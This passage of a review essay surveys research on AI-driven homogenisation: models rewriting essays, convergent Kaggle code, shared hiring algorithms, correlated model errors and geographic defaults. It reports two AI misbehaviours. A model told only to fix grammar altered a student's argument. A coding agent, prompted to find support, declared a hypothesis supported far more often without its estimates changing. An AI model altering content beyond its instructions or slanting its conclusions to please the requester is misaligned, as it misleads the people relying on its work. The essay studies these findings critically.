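Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting changes style but largely preserves content, because 87 per cent of the similarity scores between an original and its rewrite were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues disagree. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with expert feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

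The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar correction changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. The expert feedback, which covered content as well as grammar, does not seem to explain such changes, because the models' revisions became more alike without it.

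The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An embedding of a whole text mainly reflects its topic, and reversing the meaning of one sentence barely changes it. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories written without AI had an average similarity of 0.83 to a random AI idea on the same topic. That experiment also used an OpenAI embedding, though possibly a different one. At a score of 0.95, the model is therefore unlikely to have changed the subject, but it could still have changed the conclusion.

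Abdulhai and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. They plotted the drafts along the two dimensions in which the embeddings varied most, which makes a shared shift easy to see but hard to interpret as a change of meaning. Some of the shift may be stylistic, since the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used many more adjectives. The kind of text also matters, because a model can soften or reverse the position in an opinion essay, while many of the texts that Sourati and colleagues used were stories, which have no such position.

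When models rewrite a text, they usually seem to keep most of the content but sometimes change the main point. To find out how often the point changes, researchers could have people read either the original or the rewrite and say what position the author takes.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people, 55 of whom were randomly given access to GPT-4o mini, wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Compared with people who had no access, heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely to write an essay that took neither side, according to a language model that classified the essays. But participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the random assignment doesn't show that heavy use caused this difference. Someone with no firm opinion may be happier to let the chatbot write. Light users, who wrote most of the text themselves, produced essays much like those of the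 people without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

A change of meaning can have practical consequences, for example in peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human and one classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on the clarity and significance of the research. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences in the papers as the cause, but reviewers who let a model write for them may also be more lenient or less careful.

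### Similar code, varied approaches

Wording is easier to separate from ideas in computer code, because two programs can share variable names but use different methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* covers 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors try to make the best predictions from the same data.

The most striking change is in the choice of seed, the fixed number from which programs often start generating random numbers so that other people can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but many programmers use 42, a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 92 per cent by May 2026. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and the study's estimates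 imply growth of about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

The code also became more alike in its overall wording, but not clearly in its approach. The study measures wording by counting short sequences of symbols, and approach with an embedding made for code. Tests on artificial programs confirmed that the embedding groups programs by method even when their variable names differ. After ChatGPT, the average wording distance between programs in the same contest began to fall by 0.0017 a month, from about 0.78. The change in approach was smaller and not statistically significant. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine learning algorithms didn't. The results were similar for people who had already been competing before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain them.

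Approaches may have become less varied even though the measured change wasn't significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a monthly fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so variety of approach could have fallen as much as variety of wording. A second measure, the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differ, is firmer evidence that approaches stayed varied, because it fell for wording but, if anything, rose slightly for approach. But contests with more AI-written comments also had more similar approaches, although this link was only about half as strong as the one for wording. Approaches therefore probably converged less than wording, and perhaps not at all.

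*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* attributes the pattern to what people leave the model to decide. A programmer may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not which seed, so the model uses its default. This explanation fits the writing experiments too, since the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study asked GPT-4 for the idea itself, and their ideas became more alike. Kaggle competitors also have a reason to be different that someone writing an email to their boss doesn't, because a competitor who does what everyone else does is unlikely to win.

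*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports that methods varied even when AI did the whole analysis without human help. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run programs, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human research teams had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. The paper concludes that Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more varied.

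The totals overstate some of this variety, since an agent could try the same long list of analyses every time. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no answers. Claude Code's estimates also varied less than the human teams' on housing, health and an overall index of support. Because no people took part, the experiment can't show whether researchers who work with these agents will choose more similar methods.

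The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. If many researchers phrased their requests in the same leading way, they could all reach the same conclusion from quite different analyses.

### How writers and a shared model might change each other

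Most of these experiments are over in an hour or less, but people may use a model for years, and developers may train the next model on what those people write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model to work out where this could lead. They describe a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as how often the writer chooses one phrasing over another. At each step the style changes from p to

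p′ = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq],

where r is the style the writer prefers, q is the language model's style, λ is how strongly the writer conforms to the model, and α is how quickly the writer changes.

Suppose Anna prefers to use contractions such as "don't" in 80 per cent of the places where she could, Ben prefers 20 per cent, and the model uses them in 10 per cent. If λ is 0.5, Anna's target is halfway between 80 and 10, which is 45 per cent. With an α of 0.1, she moves a tenth of the way there in the first step, to 76.5 per cent, and gets closer with every step. Ben ends up at 15 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. In general, it shrinks to (1 − λ) times its original size, and α affects only how long this takes.

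Thejaswi and colleagues then let the developer retrain the model on its users' writing, so its style moves towards their average. In the example, the model ends up at 50 per cent, Anna at 65 and Ben at 35, so Anna and Ben are again 30 points apart. If everyone conforms equally, retraining changes the style people move towards but not how far apart they end up.

A model can preserve more of the difference if each writer has a personalised version that learns partly from their own texts and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the share of feedback from the writer's own texts, the difference ends up at (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times its original size.

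| Type of model | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared and fixed | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Shared and retrained on both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who conformed to different degrees. Retraining a shared model left less variety than keeping it fixed. With personalised models, raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled the remaining variety. They chose these settings for illustration, so the results don't predict how much variety real writers will lose.

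People can also choose how much to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues give each writer a reward b for writing in the standard style, which readers may find clearer, a cost c for departing from their own style, and a value θ for being different from other writers. When one writer conforms, the others stand out less, but the writer has no reason to take that into account. If all writers have the same b, c and θ, and b is greater than 2θ, each will choose

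λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c),

while the best choice for the group is

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c).

With b = 3 and c = θ = 1, writers choose a λ of 2/3, though 1/2 would be better for everyone. At 1/2, variety, measured by squared distances between styles, would be 2.25 times as great. This is a precise version of the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe. The dilemma disappears if nobody values being different (θ = 0), because conforming is then useful standardisation. The formulas assume that writers depart from the model's style in unrelated ways.

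A more important assumption is that the preferred style r never changes. Anna always feels some pull back towards 80 per cent, however long she uses the model. But people may come to prefer the way they have been writing. If r is always equal to the current style p, the rule becomes

p′ = (1 − αλ)p + αλq,

and with a fixed shared model even a weak pull eventually brings everyone to the same style. Anna and Ben would both end up at 10 per cent. The tentative finding by de Rooij and Biskjaer that ideas stay more alike after people stop using AI is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Thejaswi and colleagues suggest following real writers over time, with fixed, retrained and personalised models, to measure how their styles change.

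## What happens when many institutions decide with the same model?

When many employers, lenders or hospitals use the same or similar models to decide about people, they may make worse choices as a group, and the same people may lose out at all of them. A job applicant can't discard a rejection the way a writer can delete a model's suggestion.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions if everyone uses it. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value to an employer, but the firms see only rankings that contain random errors. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms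 the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's staff put the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The errors follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor (here 2 for the staff and about 2.19 for the algorithm). The average value of a firm's hire is then:

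| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.39 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and average 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 they would get if both relied on their staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

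The first firm to hire improves its average from 7.14 to 7.37. But the second firm now gets the algorithm's second choice, and its average falls from 5.27 to 5.00. If the algorithm has underrated the best candidate, using the same ranking again can't correct the mistake, but a second group of staff might notice it.

The general proof needs two conditions. One is that an independent second opinion is worth having: when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either is better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since a good candidate is then more likely to be left. Write U_A and U_H for the average value of the first hire when that firm uses the algorithm or its staff. Write U_AH for the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second its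 staff, and so on. Kleinberg and Raghavan raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it has no preference between the two methods:

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

Under the first condition, the algorithm is more accurate than the staff at this point. Under the second, U_AH is less than U_HH, so the firms' total with the algorithm, U_A + U_AA, is less than their total with their own staff, U_H + U_HH. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms have a positive reason to choose it, but their total is still lower than with their own staff.

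A much more accurate algorithm would improve hiring even if both firms used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on the kind of errors. It holds for the Mallows model whatever the candidates are worth. If the errors are random amounts added to each candidate's value, they prove it only for three candidates and two common error distributions. With 15 candidates, under one of those distributions, the second firm can do better by sharing the algorithm than by using equally accurate staff. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference.

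The losses in the numerical examples are small. One is about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible, especially if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces.

### How markets change the result

The model has only two firms, and its candidates accept any offer, so it leaves out much of how hiring works. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), consider many firms and let applicants choose between offers. Hedden and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, explain why independent assessment can do very well in this setting. An applicant needs a high enough score from only one firm, and with many firms the best applicants almost certainly get one. A single shared algorithm makes the same mistakes however many firms use it. But independent assessment does this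 well only if very large errors are rare. If they are common, the highest of many scores mostly reflects luck, and independent assessment comes close to choosing at random.

Applicants can also benefit from a shared algorithm. Anyone it ranks highly enough gets an offer from every firm and can take the one they like best. Peng and Garg show that every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice as when firms assess applicants independently, although some are less likely to get a job at all.

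Firms may also change their behaviour when they know that others use the same algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes can improve drastically if firms account for competition for the same candidates instead of just following the ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan cite a similar limit, under which self-interested firms achieve at least half of the best possible total value, and say that the loss is usually much smaller than this limit allows.

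It is less clear that language models would adjust in the same way. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models choose for shippers. Their choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings changed in response to those choices. The same paper describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded players for choosing differently from one another, while people learned to differ.

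Hedden and Raghavan point out that independent firms do well partly because they have more information between them. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' assessments could do even better. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such an average produced the best hires, independent firms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But somebody would have to pay for all those assessments and combine them, which may not be practical.

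Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may prevent people from learning. If a hiring platform wrongly gives some candidates low scores, employers don't hire them and never find out that the scores were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, people more often failed to identify the better option than when separate groups kept their own records.

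In finance, the main worry is that many firms will make the same mistake at once. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had warned about many firms relying on one foundation model. If such a model underestimated a risk, many lenders could make the same bad loans, then all cut back when the losses appeared. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium share this worry. The danger is older than foundation models. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Citron and Pasquale's account of how converging credit assessment methods "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". These warnings don't show how similar financial firms' decisions are today.

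### Measuring who fails everywhere

A hiring market can work well on average while the same people lose out at every firm. The outcome homogenisation ratio measures this. For any number of systems, Bommasani and colleagues write it as

H = P(every system fails the person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where p₁ is the share of people whom the first system fails, and so on for all k systems. A failure can be a wrong classification or, where no right answer exists, simply a rejection.

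Suppose three employers each reject 30 per cent of the same pool of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 2.7 per cent of applicants (0.3³) will be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 12 per cent, the ratio of actual to expected rejections is about 4.4. If all three use exactly the same model and criteria, they reject the same 30 per cent, and the ratio is about 11.

These numbers are hard to compare between settings because the highest possible ratio depends on how many systems there are and how often they fail. Full agreement would give a ratio of 123 with five employers instead of three, and 400 with three employers who each reject only 5 per cent. An appendix to the 2022 paper suggests instead dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the failure rate of the best system. In the example, this gives 40 per cent for partial overlap and 100 per cent for full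 agreement, as full agreement always does when the systems have equal failure rates.

### Does sharing data or models cause shared failures?

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained small models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally led to higher ratios, even though the error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, partly because so few people were misjudged by every model that small changes in their number affect the ratio a lot.

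The ratios were also higher for individuals than for racial groups. This can happen when two systems fail the same half of every group. No group then does worse than another, but both systems fail the same people.

The results for shared foundation models were less consistent. Bommasani and colleagues trained models on photographs of celebrities to predict whether someone was wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected models built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch had the highest ratios. Those models may have learned oddities of the celebrity photographs that CLIP's much broader training helped to avoid. Among the models built on CLIP, training only a final layer gave higher ratios than fine-tuning the whole model.

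Training only a final layer also gave the highest ratios in tests of RoBERTa, a language model, on four text classification tasks. But a method that left 99.92 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave ratios about as low as full fine-tuning did, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to the ratio. Because the four tasks used different texts, these tests could compare results only for men and women as groups, not for individuals.

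*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, comparing three systems on each of eleven datasets. The table shows five of the datasets, with expected rates and ratios calculated from the paper's reported failure rates.

| Task and dataset | Each system's failure rate | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio | Share of best system's failures |
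|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 | 42% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| Customer reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |

The ratio for spoken commands is very large mainly because the systems were accurate. The last column is easier to interpret and shows that when the best system failed, both of the others also failed between a third and three-fifths of the time in these datasets, so switching to another company's product would often not have helped.

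Improving a system also did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Amazon's system for judging reviews made fewer errors on WAIMAI in 2021 than in 2020, but none of the 303 reviews it newly got right was one that both competitors had got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a company could have fixed, but only 10 per cent of those it did fix.

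None of this shows that shared components caused the failures, since outsiders don't know what the companies' systems had in common. People can also fail on the same cases. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with image models on pictures of skin conditions, the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. But the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, in both their successes and their failures, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone.

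### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would match a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten. The models matched more often than that, particularly if they came from the same developer, used the same base architecture or were individually more accurate. The last finding suggests that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, because one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others and better models may be more likely to choose it.

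An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most common one. The actual share varied widely from question to question, and sometimes all 37 picked the same wrong answer.

Asking several models is a much weaker check than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If each of the 15 had independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

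But models that tend to choose the same wrong answer don't necessarily fail on the same questions. All 15 models failed on only 1.6 per cent of the Colombian questions. For a person facing many yes-or-no decisions, how often the systems fail together is what matters. Each decision has only one wrong answer, so systems that get it wrong always give the same one.

### Evidence from real job applications

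*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how other people played. The models recommended 58 per cent of applicants on average. The researchers couldn't see employers' final decisions, so they counted applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications rarely look at them.

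Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. The study calculates its baseline more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figure exceeded that baseline for every number of applications. Its most striking result comes from a small group. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 21, received no recommendation.

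The cause was more often different models assessing the same game results than one model making the same decision twice. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few applicants were assessed by the same model at different employers. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application for most of a year. An employer could avoid part of this problem by asking applicants to play again, without changing its model.

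The researchers compared these results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single company. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judge independently will still tend to reject the weakest. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so researchers can't use them to tell how much of the excess was unfair.

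The researchers also had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, with usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But people apply for only some jobs. In simulated applications to positions that had attracted overlapping groups of applicants, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

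Combining results from many employers can also hide unequal treatment of groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent from White applicants. That gap is small enough to pass the usual US test for discrimination, which a group fails if its success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. When each position was tested separately, 10.6 per cent failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

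### What would independent systems look like?

Even employers who share nothing will agree to some extent, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose the three employers from the earlier example each reject 10 per cent of a stronger half of applicants and 50 per cent of a weaker half. Each still rejects 30 per cent overall. If their decisions within each half are independent, the share who fail everywhere is

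0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 6.3 per cent.

That is already 2.3 times the 2.7 per cent from the simple calculation. An observed rate of 12 per cent would be 4.4 times the simple baseline but only 1.9 times this higher one.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied the same idea to language models. They used test results from 72 models on 14,042 questions and from 451 models on 11,994 harder questions. Earlier measures, including Kim and colleagues', didn't account for differences in question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues accounted for them, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

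This doesn't settle the matter, because they had to estimate the questions' difficulty from the same answers. If all the models share a weakness, the calculation counts the questions it affects as hard, and the weakness doesn't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For the group of 72 models, they couldn't tell whether there was real monoculture. In the larger group, models clustered by developer and model family, not by the subjects they were good at, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence that some of the monoculture is real.

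Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out. They argue that what is hard for models may be easy for people, and they had no trouble labelling the emotions in faces that all three commercial systems got wrong. The plain rate is a good measure of how many people are affected, because someone who fails everywhere bears the consequences whether or not their case was hard. But to show that shared models are to blame, or that using different ones would help, researchers need to account for difficulty.

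### When is it wrong to exclude someone everywhere?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a bad decision can become a more serious wrong when it is repeated at scale. If one employer rejects you for an arbitrary reason, the next may judge you differently. If all employers use the same algorithm, the same arbitrary judgement can shut you out of a range of opportunities. This is wrong even if the people excluded don't belong to a disadvantaged group.

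Bommasani and colleagues, including Creel, draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to explain why losing all access to work, education or credit is much worse than missing a single chance. People need these things to take part in society as equals. In a later manuscript, Creel adds that people who lose all access have a reasonable complaint if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to someone else.

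Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without jobs depends mainly on the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not firms share an algorithm. Independent assessment only changes which ten. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm isn't always riskier for disadvantaged groups either. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one will exclude that whole group. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but independent ones still could by chance.

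They also argue that a consistent rule may be fairer than scattered human judgement. Human errors aren't independent either, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with non-native accents. Such a bias may be easier to find and remove in a single algorithm. Some philosophers think fairness requires giving people chances in proportion to their merit, but this doesn't necessarily favour independent assessment. Suppose two candidates deserve chances of 90 and 10 per cent. An accurate algorithm that always picks the stronger one gives them 100 and 0, which is closer to what they deserve than the 50 and 50 they would get from very erratic judges. This argument depends on the algorithm measuring merit accurately, which the pymetrics study couldn't check.

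A shared algorithm might still leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this is unlikely, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. Real products can be less responsive, as the pymetrics system was during the 330 days when old game results still counted.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under independent assessment, but they object that this assumes there are more jobs to fill. That objection is much weaker for things that aren't in fixed supply. A lender may be able to approve every applicant who meets its standard, and a company that sells speech recognition can serve another customer without turning anyone away. In such cases, a second system that makes different mistakes can reduce the number of people left with nothing.

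## Which places do general-purpose models show by default?

When someone asks a chatbot to help plan a holiday or illustrate a leaflet and leaves a choice open, the model's default fills the gap. Places are convenient for studying these defaults because the options are easier to list than, for example, metaphors for time. There are about 200 countries, and anyone can check which ones a model names.

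The geographers Zilong Liu and Krzysztof Janowicz, of the University of Vienna, have done much of this research with co-authors. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. ChatGPT-4o tends to name Canada when asked for a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to choose Japan when asked to describe people in a specific country. OpenAI's image models tend to show St Stephen's Cathedral when asked for a picture of Vienna. None of these answers is wrong, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to complain.

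The Japan example comes from *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025), which tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. A few places dominated the models' answers, and their dominance didn't match their prominence in the real world.

### Countries, zoos and wetlands

The country a model names most often can depend on trivial changes in the wording of a request. Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Geography According to ChatGPT*, sent GPT-5.1 each of two wordings 200 times at a low temperature of 0.3. It answered Japan 168 times to "Name a country, please" and Canada 104 times to "Please name a country". No third country appeared until they raised the temperature to 1.

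The country a model names most often also changes between versions. GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 attempts, while GPT-5 mostly named Japan and chose Brazil four times. If a travel site let the model pick its "country of the day", upgrading from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would replace Brazil with Japan on most days.

For other kinds of place, the models' answers agree. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) tests 11 language models on 297 geographic categories using category production, a psychology method in which participants name members of a category and researchers count the answers. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people see some members of a category as more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin among birds, and the study looks for the same pattern in models. According to Janowicz and colleagues, all 11 models consistently named San Diego Zoo as their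 zoo, ten named the Everglades as their wetland, and eight mostly named Paris as their city. Across the categories, the places were disproportionately in the United States and the rest of the West.

Switching models may therefore change which country appears in an answer, but probably not which zoo. Janowicz and colleagues argue that the most common examples in the training data can't fully explain these defaults, because they don't readily account for the effect of rewording or the differences between GPT versions. Later training differs between versions and can make a model's answers less varied, so it may explain some of this.

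### Counting places with Hill numbers

To compare models, researchers need to express how varied a set of places is as a single number. Liu and his co-authors borrow one from ecology, where it measures the variety of species in a habitat. If p_i is the share of outputs that show place i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The result is an effective number of places, and the order q determines how much rare places count.

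The Hill number of order 0 is the number of different places, because each place counts as one however often it appears. It tends to grow with sample size, since more outputs give rare places more chances to appear. At order 1, the formula divides by zero, but its limit as q approaches 1 is exp(−Σ p ln p), the effective number of ideas from the earlier discussion of metaphors. At order 2, the Hill number is 1/Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two outputs picked at random show the same place, so the most common places affect it most.

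Of 30 pictures of Vienna generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 1, 29 had St Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground and one had the Karlskirche, a baroque church. The Hill number at order 0 is 2, which overstates the model's variety. It falls to about 1.16 at order 1 and about 1.07 at order 2, because two pictures picked at random would show the same building nearly 94 per cent of the time.

The ordinary Hill number treats a second church as just as different from the cathedral as an opera house or a river would be. An extended version, the Leinster–Cobbold number, discounts similar places. It gives each pair of places a similarity z_ij between 0 and 1 and replaces the formula with

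D_q = (Σ p_i (Σ_j z_ij p_j)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

The inner sum is the share of outputs that show place i, plus part of the share for each place that resembles it. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) takes the similarities from Wikidata, a public database that links things to the categories they belong to. If the shortest route between two landmarks has d links, their similarity is 1/(1 + d). The cathedral and the Karlskirche are three links apart, so their similarity is 0.25. Accounting for similarity lowers the figures for GPT Image 1 from 2, 1.16 and 1.07 to about 1.11, 1.07 and 1.05.

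The discounted number is never higher than the ordinary one. A place is completely similar to itself, so the inner sum is always at least p_i. Each place therefore counts as at least as common as before, so the effective number falls or stays the same. One sentence in the Vienna paper has this relationship reversed, but the paper's results are consistent with the correct one.

The size of the discount depends on a fairly crude scale. Every pair of landmarks in the study has a similarity of at least 0.2, even the cathedral and the Danube. If a model showed ten landmarks equally often and every pair scored 0.2, the discounted number would be only 3.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are considerably less diverse than the ordinary Hill number suggests, but part of that difference comes from the scale's minimum of 0.2.

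### Thirty pictures of Vienna

In the Vienna study, Liu and colleagues sent the request "Generate an image of Vienna" to each of five OpenAI image models in 30 separate sessions. They also sent it 30 times to GPT-4o, a language model that rewrites the request in more detail before passing it to GPT Image 1 or GPT Image 1 Mini. One rewritten request asked for both St Stephen's Cathedral and the State Opera, and the resulting image showed them together, although nobody could see both from that viewpoint.

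The researchers recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture. The effective numbers below are calculated from their session records and leave out pictures without an identifiable Vienna landmark.

| Model | Cathedral | Another Vienna landmark | None identified | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 2.49 | 1.90 |
| DALL·E 3 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 1.77 | 1.46 |
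| GPT Image 1 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 19 | 11 | 0 | 2.55 | 2.09 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 3.02 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o with an image model | 21 | 9 | 0 | 2.91 | 1.96 |

The cathedral was the most common landmark for every model, but the models differed in how often they showed anything else. With only 30 pictures per model, chance could easily explain the difference between 18 and 21 cathedrals, but not the difference between 18 and 29.

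Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2, the oldest model, had the most even spread of landmarks by the ordinary Hill number. This is true only if its ten unidentified pictures count together as one more place. Some of those pictures resembled landmarks in other cities, such as Milan Cathedral, Ulm Minster or Brussels Town Hall, and others contained misspellings such as "VIEEN", so counting them treats errors as variety. Without them, GPT Image 1.5, the newest model in the study, has the most even spread.

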